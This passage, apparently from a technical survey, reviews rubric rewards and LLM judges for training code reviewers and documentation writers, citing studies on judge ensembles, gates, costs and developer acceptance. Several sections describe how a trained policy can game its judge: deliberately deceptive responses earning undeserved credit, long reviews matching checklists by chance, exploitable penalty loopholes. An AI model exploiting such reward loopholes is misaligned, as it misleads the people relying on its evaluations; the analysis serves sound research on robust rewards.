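Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the plain mark, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The generic criteria did poorly because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, they missed the specific requirements of each question.

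The 31% overstates what the rubric format contributes, because the rubrics contained information from the reference answers that the judge giving the plain mark didn't see. Compared with the judge that did see the reference answer, the gains were small but consistent. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy both in training and on HealthBench. That overlap doesn't affect the GPQA-Diamond results, because the answers there are multiple choice.

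Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights can be brittle, which may be why the explicit sum did slightly worse. But an overall mark is harder to audit. If a judge gives review B a 6, the score doesn't show whether the judge detected the invented defect.

The explicit sum also depends on each weight having the right sign. Pitfalls have a positive weight on the assumption that each one describes good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. But one pitfall in the published examples is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If a judge marked it as met and the program added the weight, the policy would earn credit for leaving out a safety warning. Removing the pitfalls in a separate experiment left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate automatically, but confused signs could be another reason.

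### Do rubrics help small judges?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained the policy with four different judges, each giving one overall mark with or without the rubric. The policies scored as follows on medical questions:

| Judge used in training | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
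| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

They conclude that rubrics especially help small judges, but in this table that depends on the last row. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, and with a rubric the smallest Qwen judge unexpectedly produced a better policy than the two larger ones, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

A test that involved no training gives better support. The researchers took about 3,000 medical answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. They measured how often judges of various sizes scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, and the smaller judges improved the most.

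### Criteria that shouldn't cancel out

In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduces this problem by grouping criteria that must all hold before any of them earns credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score for the other criteria it depends on. For example, a review might recommend `?` placeholders as a matter of style without noticing the injection, and a plain sum would still give it full credit for a working fix.

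Weights can also add up in ways the rubric's author didn't intend. If a rubric had eight criteria about security and one about clarity, security would dominate the reward even if no single item had a large weight. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) compares reviews on each dimension separately and averages the results, so that clarity counts as much as security. That might give clarity too much weight in code review, since most programmers would accept a clumsily written review if it found a real vulnerability.

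The strictest remedy is a hard gate, which works like Cognition's blocking criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model at Huawei to answer questions about images. Their rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones. A response gets a reward of zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more.

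If both defects in the pull request were essential, review A and the empty review would both get zero, while B would keep its 0.75. The advantages would be −0.98 for A and C, +0.70 for B and +1.26 for D. These advantages push the policy strongly towards finding both defects, but they give A no credit for finding the more dangerous one. If only the injection were essential, A would keep its 0.75 and the empty review would get zero.

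Gates can also stop the policy from learning, because if no review in a group finds both defects, every reward in that group is zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists preserving partial credit as one requirement for a rubric reward used with GRPO. A developer might start with partial credit and add the gates once the policy finds both defects fairly often.

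### Using a program for part of the rubric

Yu and colleagues also decide for each criterion whether a program can check it. If the response should state a time or a number, a language model extracts the value and a program compares it with the correct one. For criteria that need interpretation, the same model judges the response and gives no, half or full credit.

The model never sees the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that didn't contain it. When extracting a value, it doesn't see the correct one either, so it can't copy it. To test these restrictions, the researchers constructed 1,000 bad responses and measured how often the model gave undeserved credit:

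| Setting | Wrong but plausible | Deliberately deceptive | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Nothing hidden | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No checking program | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference. During training, a policy produces many unusual responses and repeats whatever earns credit, so the judge's error rates on bad responses matter more than their size suggests.

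The method should also work for parts of code review. A model could extract the line number that a review gives for the injection, without being shown the correct one, and a program could then check whether they match. Hiding the source material from the judge is harder, because the judge needs the diff to tell whether a reported defect is real.

The judge also needed training. Before training, it judged only 71.7% of the criteria correctly, with formatting errors counted as wrong. Supervised training on verdicts from stronger models raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%.

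The whole system beat training on correct final answers alone with each of three training sets. The average score across 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These comparisons change the rubrics, gates and grading method at the same time, so they can't show how much the gates contributed.

### Comparing two responses

A judge can also choose the better of two reviews. A developer could have it compare every pair in the group and use each review's share of wins as its reward. The judge would have to choose between A and B, which means deciding whether missing a real defect is worse than inventing one. Four reviews make six pairs, but 16 make 120, so the compute needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the size of the group.

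The results depend heavily on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Before this training, the model scored 26.6%.

| Judge | Overall marks | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.7% | 30.6% |
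| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 17.2% |

With Gemini's choices as the reward, the model scored well below where it started. Removing the rubric from Gemini's prompt raised the score to 24.6%, still worse than no training. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemini's preferences between pairs are poorly calibrated.

### Several judges

The main subject of *Judging the Judges* is how to combine judges that give overall marks. On all the English HealthBench conversations, Liu and colleagues found that changing only the judge moved the trained model's score between 29.6% and 33.9%. They therefore propose Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), which works as follows:

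1. Two judges read the rubric and rate the response from 1 to 5.
2. For each judge, a program reads the probabilities behind the rating. A judge might put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, which gives an expected rating of 3.6.
3. The program averages the two expected ratings, giving more weight to the judge whose probabilities are less spread out.
4. If the judges differ by more than a threshold, the program replaces the response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The response's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update.

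In the medical runs, the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The last step would have reduced the effect of the wrong verdict on review A if a second judge had disagreed strongly enough. A's reward would have become 0.67, the average of the other three, and the advantages would have been 0 for A, +0.31 for B, −1.54 for C and +1.23 for D. The values for B, C and D are close to those that correct verdicts would have given.

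| Training judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and disagreements dropped | 36.4% |

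Simply averaging two judges was worse than using the better one alone, but the full RaRE method beat each individual judge by at least 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the test grader, but RaRE also came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best individual judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

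The medical result may be less reliable than it looks in the table. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds for dropping responses on the 1,000-conversation subset. The score was 31.4% with no responses dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped, 33.0% with 5% and 30.1% with 9%. It's hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score and dropping 5% would raise it. Ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same pattern, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't account for that variation because they cover only the choice of test questions.

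Disagreement can also mean that one judge is right and the other is wrong. One response argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although an essential criterion required the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. The threshold removed about a quarter of the 25,600 responses from runs with those two judges, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the removed responses. If the stricter judge was usually right, the method discarded useful corrections to GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

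Disagreement between judges also can't reveal a mistake that both make. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several judges with human verdicts on essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts. Language models from three other companies repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by one judge, a classifier called Jev. If the mistakes were independent, the expected figure would be about 50%. These results don't establish how often judges share mistakes about code, or how their mistakes grow when a policy trains against them.

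### What judging costs

The judge has to grade every rollout, including the bad ones. Liu and colleagues report what they paid for the judges in a run of 100 training steps, which produced 6,400 responses:

| Judges | Total cost | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as one of RaRE's two judges | $0.99 | 0.015 cents |
| Both RaRE judges | $4.46 | 0.07 cents |
| GPT-4o alone | $18.42 | 0.29 cents |

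The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 33.5% on HealthBench, below RaRE's 36.4%, so the more expensive judge didn't help here. Grading a batch with two judges took about 2 seconds instead of 1, because the program called them one after the other.

These costs are low partly because the judges read the whole rubric at once and returned a single number. With 7.5 criteria per question and a separate call for each, the same run would need about 48,000 calls per judge. The cost may not grow as much, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate calls raise it far less than they raise the number of requests.

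Judges that write no text are cheaper still. Jev returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, and in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, 5,003 verdicts cost $0.063 in total. The three language models in the main comparison cost 29 to 325 times as much. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers, Jev agreed with the human verdicts 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.1–79.2% for the language models. On HealthBench, it agreed 77.1% of the time, within the language models' range of 70.4–79.6%. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't train a policy with Jev or test it on code.

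*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts and policies trained with a probe, a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o labelled the probe's 500 training responses for about $2.43. During reinforcement learning, the probe needed 2.33 hours of judging time and the larger judge needed 24.98. The full training run sped up by less than those hours suggest, because the judging calls run in parallel and the rest of the training still takes time. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on science questions, 0.643 against 0.594.

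For agents, the delay from judging can be as much of a problem as the price. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Most of the overhead came from training having to wait for verdicts, so the judge starts while rollouts are still running. Using the coding agent Codex as the judge instead cost about a hundred times as much.

Software tasks will probably vary just as widely. A judge grading a review of the shop's pull request needs to read only a short diff and a few paragraphs of text. A judge grading how an agent refactored a large project may have to read hundreds of tool calls or explore the repository, and do so for each of the 16 or so attempts in a group.

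## Training models to review code

The rubric for the shop's pull request works because its author already knows about both defects. Nobody has a complete list of the defects in most real pull requests, so researchers training models to review code have had to get the reward from somewhere else.

A developer could reward the policy for writing comments close to those that human reviewers left on old pull requests, which are plentiful in public GitHub projects. But a reviewer usually raises only a few of the points worth raising. If the shop's reviewer noticed only the missing null check, a policy that reports the injection has found the more dangerous defect, yet its comment matches nothing in the record. If nobody noticed the injection, the record looks the same as it would for harmless code, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

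False alarms waste time, because somebody has to read each one and study the code to work out that nothing is wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained the code reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that programmers will bypass a tool that raises too many.

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU are as unreliable for reviews as they are for documentation. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Python library for Telegram bots. The new code read `keyboard[0][0]` without checking that the keyboard's rows were lists. The human reviewer wrote that `check_keyboard_type([1])` would raise an exception. Codex wrote that inputs such as `[]`, `[[]]` or `[1]` could raise errors instead of returning False. Both comments make the same complaint, but their BLEU-4 score is 0.00 out of 100. Comparing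 their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, gives 54.59, which is better but still hardly identifies the match.

### Rewarding the next edit

In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds of reward in a system called CoRAL. They used 176,616 review rounds from GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Each round has the submitted code, a human comment, and the programmer's revision in response. They first fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B to reproduce the human comments, as a baseline. Then they trained that model further with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

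One reward was the similarity in meaning between the policy's comment and the human one, again measured with embeddings. The other measured whether the comment helped with the next code change. The researchers fine-tuned another CodeLlama-7B to revise code in response to a comment, gave it the policy's comment, and compared the result with the programmer's real revision. They tried two measures of the match: CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, and the revising model's loss, which is low when the model assigns the real revision a high probability.

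| Training | Median BLEU | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.05 | |
| Similarity to the human comment | 7.68 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Next edit, by loss (lower is better) | 7.31 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Next edit, by CrystalBLEU | 8.67 | 0.77 → 0.84 |

The CrystalBLEU reward did best, although it never compares the policy's comment with the human one. BLEU is a strange choice for the main result, since the paper argues that good comments can differ in wording. A comparison of 1,000 pairs provides better evidence. The language model o3-mini judged CoRAL's comments more useful than the baseline's in 70% of the pairs and less useful in 25%. It agreed with a human on 76 of 100 sampled pairs.

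The revising model already scored 0.77 before reinforcement learning, when the policy's comments had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the human ones. Much of that score probably came from code that stays the same, or from fixes the model could make without the comment, so the comment determines only part of the reward. The reward still depends on what the human reviewer noticed. If the shop's programmer restored only the null check, a comment about the injection would lead to a different revision and score lower.

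### A judge with linters

Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé (2025), in *CRScore++*, replaced the human comments with a judge and some ordinary programming tools. A linter scans code for known problems without running it, and a code-smell detector looks for signs of poor design, such as a very long function. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads 20,888 Python changes, together with the findings of a linter and a smell detector, and writes a review of each. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learn to imitate these reviews.
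2. Each model writes 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes. A judge based on GPT-4o mini lists the topics that a review should cover, taking the tools' findings into account, and scores each review from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance.
3. The researchers pair up reviews whose scores differ by at least 2 and train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better review more likely relative to the worse one.

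This differs from the training loop in GRPO, because the judge scores a fixed set of reviews and never sees what the policy writes as it learns. The 7-billion-parameter model got these scores on Python changes, again from GPT-4o mini, on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Human comments from GitHub | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
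| Imitation (step 1) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Imitation and DPO | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The model performed much worse after training on human comments than it did with no training. Kapadnis and colleagues blame noise in the comments, which is reasonable. But the test also favours reviews that cover many topics, and human reviewers often write one sentence about one problem.

GPT-4o mini was the teacher, the basis of the training judge, and the test judge, so the human ratings are an important independent check. People rated reviews of 100 code changes on a scale from 1 to 5. For the smaller model on Python, DPO raised comprehensiveness from 3.56 to 3.91 and lowered conciseness from 3.71 to 3.26, while relevance hardly changed (3.17 to 3.19). On Java, relevance fell from 3.46 to 3.19. The test judge's relevance scores, however, rose in both languages. DPO did teach the model to cover more,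 but the claim that it made the reviews more relevant looks doubtful.

A separate test scored how accurately the models used the tools' findings. On Python, DPO lowered this score from 3.38 to 2.97 for the smaller model and from 3.59 to 3.29 for the larger one. The paper describes accuracy as stable, but these drops seem too large for that description.

A linter could probably flag the shop's new query, because building SQL out of strings is a well-known mistake. It would have more trouble catching the missing null check, which was in the deleted lines. Products often combine linters with language models anyway. GitHub announced in *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) that its reviewer would pair a language model with the linter ESLint and the security scanner CodeQL.

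### Checklists from rewritten pull requests

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticises code. Human trainers inserted bugs into code and then compared critiques of it, so they knew what a good critique should mention. On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems.

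*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates something similar with GPT-4o. For each merged pull request, GPT-4o first writes an instruction that explains what the change should achieve. It then follows that instruction to modify the original code, producing a draft to review. Finally, it compares the draft with the code that the project merged and turns the differences into review comments and a checklist.

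If the shop had merged a version of `find_orders` with the null check and GPT-4o's draft had left it out, the checklist would contain an item about the missing check. The method's main attraction is that no human needs to notice the omission. Its weakness is that a difference isn't always a defect. GPT-4o might raise an error for a visitor who hasn't logged in, where the project returns an empty list, and either could be acceptable. Twenty reviewers gave a sample of 30 cases an average rating of 4.13, presumably out of 5, so most of the checklists seem sensible.

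The researchers started with about 200,000 pull requests and kept about 45,000, all of which change a single file. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on 41,700 of them and then applied Checklist Reward Policy Optimization (CRPO), which is GRPO with this reward:

> reward = checklist score × length factor

The length factor is 1 for a review of normal length and shrinks when the review is much longer than the reference. Without it, a policy could write very long reviews that match more items by chance. CRPO also drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model.

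The test set has 2,500 pull requests. Checklist coverage counts for 90% of the score. The other 10% comes from bug-free changes, where the correct review is "No comment".

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.50 | 24.10 | 25.73 |
| 14 billion parameters | 25.19 | 28.38 | 30.21 |

Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.6 and 1.8 points. The improvement of "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4o, which went from 29.40 to 41.12 through supervised fine-tuning alone. Since GPT-4o also wrote the checklists, it may have learned more easily to produce what they contain.

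Two further runs with the smaller model tested parts of the reward. Replacing the checklist with a plain judge gave a score of 25.12, only 0.6 points below the full method, which is weak evidence that the checklist matters. Removing the length factor gave a similar score, 25.35, but BLEU-1 fell from 11.52 to 3.25, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to very long reviews that superficially match the checklist. BLEU was useful here because it showed a change that barely affected the checklist score.

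### Rewarding the repaired code

A more radical approach is to ignore what the review says and run the code that results from it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a system called CTRL. The policy is a critic:

1. The critic receives a programming problem and an attempted solution, and writes several critiques. Each contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the solution is correct.
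2. Another model, which stays fixed, revises the solution once for each critique.
3. A sandbox runs each revised solution against the problem's unit tests. The critique earns 1 if the solution passes them all and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO compares the critiques with each other.

The critic and the revising model both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and training used 18,820 competitive programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the critic on critiques written by a model that had access to the test results. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult problems. "Broken" is the share of all problems on which a correct solution became wrong.

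| Critic | Solved after revision | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88% | |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.36% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.03% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% | 0.85% |

CTRL is the clearest success among the four systems, because the tests measure something that matters and there is no judge. One round with CTRL solved as many problems as one round with an untrained critic that could see the test results.

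The gains didn't hold in every test. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.39% of the problems when it revised its solutions with critiques from CTRL, and 35.36% with critiques from the untrained Qwen model. When Qwen wrote the solutions, CTRL also raised the share that ran out of time from 10.54% to 16.61%.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards a model for correct critiques, with the aim of making it better at writing code. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of coding and critique tasks scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with coding tasks alone. Training only on critiques was worse than training only on coding.

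Competitive programming is very different from pull requests, but CTRL's reward could work for the shop. One test would send `' OR '1'='1` as the status and check that no other customer's orders come back, and another would call the function for a visitor who isn't logged in.

Zhang and colleagues built c-CRAB, the benchmark behind the Telegram example, along these lines. They turn human review comments into tests, have a coding agent revise the pull request according to a model's review, and run the tests on the revised code. In March 2026, four review tools together passed only about 40% of the tests.

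In one c-CRAB case, a test and a judge disagreed about a review comment. A pull request limited some text to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, while Claude Code suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The judge decided that both comments raised the same concern, but the test rejected Claude Code's suggestion. The rejection seems right, because a higher limit only postpones the problem. However, the test looks for `TextField` in the source code, so it would also reject good fixes that don't use one. An over-specific rubric criterion has the same weakness.

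### What the four rewards measure

| System | Coverage | Precision | Severity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRAL | Only the human reviewer's point | Also penalises valid new points | Not measured | Only through similarity to human comments |
| CRScore++ | Topics from the judge and tools | Indirectly, through relevance | No separate score | Not measured |
| Sphinx | Checklist items | Only through length | Items count equally | Not measured |
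| CTRL | Faults that the tests catch | Only if the revision fails | Not measured | Not measured |

The rewards are a poor measure of precision, the share of a model's comments that are correct. Under Sphinx, a review of the shop's pull request that finds both defects and briefly reports a third that doesn't exist could still get full marks. Under CTRL, a false remark does not lower the reward if the revising model ignores it. The critic could also earn the reward by writing out a correct solution without identifying what was wrong with the old one.

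None of these systems gave serious defects more weight, as an ordinary rubric can. This is a shortcoming because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which reviews of AI-written pull requests focused more on style than on deeper concerns.

Tone is the least studied of the four. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 26% reported telling their AI reviewer to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments. A comment that names the injection would score well under Sphinx or CTRL even if it were rude. A rubric could include a politeness criterion, but a judge would have to apply it.

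### Precision against coverage

Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of a comment as:

> P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a typical bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 minutes in lost concentration and trust. A comment is then worth posting if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a vulnerability that would take ten hours to fix later, 2.5% is enough. A style remark that saves 4 minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct. A reviewer with one fixed confidence threshold would therefore suppress some useful warnings, post some useless remarks, or both.

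The shop's rubric puts the threshold at 50%, because naming either defect earns 3 points and inventing one loses 3. It also has a loophole, because "Reports a defect that is not there" is a single criterion and only the first invented defect is penalized. A policy that has already made one doubtful claim therefore risks little by listing every other suspicion. Subtracting points for each false report would close the loophole, but the judge would then have to check every claim separately.

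A penalty can also make a model reject more correct programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to decide whether programs were correct, with and without an extra penalty for accepting a wrong one. With the penalty, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, but the model rejected 37% of the correct programs, up from 23%. For a code reviewer, that would mean catching more bugs but raising many more false alarms. The researchers left the penalty out of their final version.

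Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. They also keep the reviewer that people use separate from the automated checks that grade code in training. The training checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and can use extra information about the task, so a few false alarms are acceptable there, but programmers using the reviewer tolerate fewer.

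### Do developers accept the comments?

Developers' reactions seem like a natural measure of a reviewer, and several studies in 2026 collected them on a large scale. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI-written comments in 341 Python projects and counted how often somebody marked the discussion as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied the CodeRabbit tool and counted a comment as accepted if it led to a code change or a new issue ticket.

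| Reviewer | What counts as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Discussion marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Discussion marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Discussion marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| Codex, at OpenAI | Code change | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | Code change or new ticket | 36.4% |

These figures don't show which tools are more accurate, partly because the definitions differ and the tools comment on different things. Functional defects made up about 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor but only 18% of Copilot's, which often concerned documentation or alternative solutions.

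The acceptance rate can depend on the code, even within one tool. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports that engineers on one production line accepted 84% of its security comments on C and C++ but 71% on Java. The rate may also depend on the reader. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance was associated with how often the developer and the project had accepted suggestions before. That study covered code suggestions, but review comments could easily follow the same pattern.

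A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong, and *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) warns against treating a rejection rate as a false-positive rate. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions not marked as resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't closed the discussion. In 112, the code was intentional. Only 67 involved an incorrect suggestion, although developers disputed or questioned others. Most unresolved comments received no reply, so nobody knows why developers ignored them.

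That doesn't excuse the tools. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects as invalid, which is a lot of wasted reading.

Acceptance also doesn't measure the bugs a reviewer misses. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) tries to measure coverage as the share of suggestions reaching the merged code that came from its review bot. If neither the bot nor any human notices the injection, the bot's score doesn't change. In the survey of practitioners, the most common complaint about AI reviews was that they were incomplete, and 54% said this happened at least half the time.

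Training a model directly on whether developers accept its review comments would probably distort its priorities. Cynthia and colleagues found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved, and that developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. A model could learn to write short comments with easy fixes, which would often be an improvement, but it could also learn not to report problems that take a day to repair.

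There is also a practical difficulty, because GRPO needs rewards for several reviews of the same pull request, but a project would normally post only one, and the reaction might come days later. A developer could train a model to predict acceptance instead, but that model would be another imperfect judge.

Emoji reactions are quicker but even less informative. In *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, written for the company behind CodeRabbit, Loker (2025) argues that a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a developer is reacting to a comment's correctness, its clarity or the team's tolerance for risk. OpenAI's figures loosely fit that concern. More than 80% of reactions to its reviewer were positive, but a much smaller share of the reviewer's comments led to a code change inside the company.

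A closed discussion doesn't prove that anybody fixed the problem, either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below 1 but accepts −3. Reformatting the line makes the reviewer's comment look out of date without fixing anything. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so the function handles the reviewer's example correctly but still has the bug. A later edit to a helper function can undo even a complete fix.

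Alenezi simulated histories of this kind with small Python programs. A rule that treated a concern as resolved once its line changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Tests written from the review comments and rerun whenever relevant code changed were wrong in 13% of such cases and caught 88.3% of the problems that came back. The histories were artificial, so the error rates on GitHub could be quite different. But a developer who wants to use acceptance as a reward could at least run tests like these before giving the policy credit.

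## Training on documentation, code quality and business processes

Documentation is harder to check than a review comment. Somebody can change and test the code a comment points at, but a paragraph of documentation can be wrong for years without making any test fail. Code quality and business processes fall in between, because programs can check a good part of each and the rest is harder to check.

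### Documentation

Suppose the policy has to write a docstring, the short description at the top of a function, for the shop's original `find_orders`. It writes:

> Return the user's orders with the given status, newest first. Return an empty list if `user` is None.

The second sentence is correct. The first contains an error, because the query doesn't sort the orders, so they may come back in any sequence. The docstring is still short and easy to read, and it covers the case a programmer is most likely to forget.

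A reward for documentation therefore needs to score agreement with the code separately from clarity and completeness. A program can check some of the agreement by calling the function with `None`, comparing the parameter names in the docstring with the real ones, and running any example code. "Newest first" is harder to check, because a test that inserts the newest order first might pass by luck. A judge that reads the query is more likely to catch the mistake. Clarity also needs a judge, as does completeness, because someone has to decide which facts a reader needs.

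The usual criteria for grading code summaries can miss false statements. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had language models rate summaries of functions from 1 to 5 on content adequacy (how much of the information in the code the summary includes), conciseness (how far it avoids unnecessary information) and fluency (how easy it is to read). A judge that applied these definitions literally could give full marks to a docstring that makes a false claim about the code. Many judges would probably deduct points for the false claim anyway, but a training reward would be safer with an explicit criterion such as "Makes no claim that the code contradicts".

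The closest training run that scored accuracy separately used ordinary text instead of code. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write summaries. A frozen copy of the model from before this training judged each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence, and the program turned the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. The program gave empty summaries 0 without calling the judge. If the judge failed to produce a valid score, the program made up to ten attempts in total.

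Two features of this design would cause problems with code. First, if the four scores counted equally, a summary with no factual consistency and full marks for everything else would still earn 0.75. A documentation reward could avoid this by treating consistency with the code as a blocking criterion, so that a docstring that contradicts the code earns nothing. Second, the judge is a copy of the model that writes the summaries. If the model misreads a function when it writes the docstring, the copy will probably misread it when grading.

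There is little work on code documentation itself. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* covers several systems that used reinforcement learning for code summaries and comments, but they mostly addressed an older problem, the mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a summary from the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can throw off the rest. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on complete summaries of its own. One of the systems, TAG, also gives the model the types of the program's elements. Published runs in which a judge grades docstrings or repository documentation against a rubric are hard to find, so the case for that method rests mainly on analogy.

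QueCos, one of the systems in the survey, has a reward that might suit documentation better than text overlap does. It adds detail to a programmer's search query, and its reward is how well the search then performs. A developer could do something similar with docstrings by giving a second model only the docstring, asking it to write code that uses the function, and running the result. The policy would then lose its reward for the false "newest first" only on tasks where the order matters, so the quality of the check would depend on the choice of tasks.

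### When judges prefer the model's prose

A Meta study gives reason to worry about relying on a model to judge clarity and completeness. Researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. Model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge.

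The researchers ruled out presentation order and length as explanations for the judges' preferences. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the models had to stay within roughly 15% of the original's length because their sections in early tests had been two or three times as long.

Using a rubric made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the usual way, the model's section scored higher than the human authors' every time. The rubrics tended to penalise the human authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency. Software documentation seems open to the same problem, because it is much easier to write criteria for the facts a page could mention than for good judgment about which to leave out.

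Meta's remedy is called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, present this kind of training as a way to make AI research agents communicate better with people. It works as follows:

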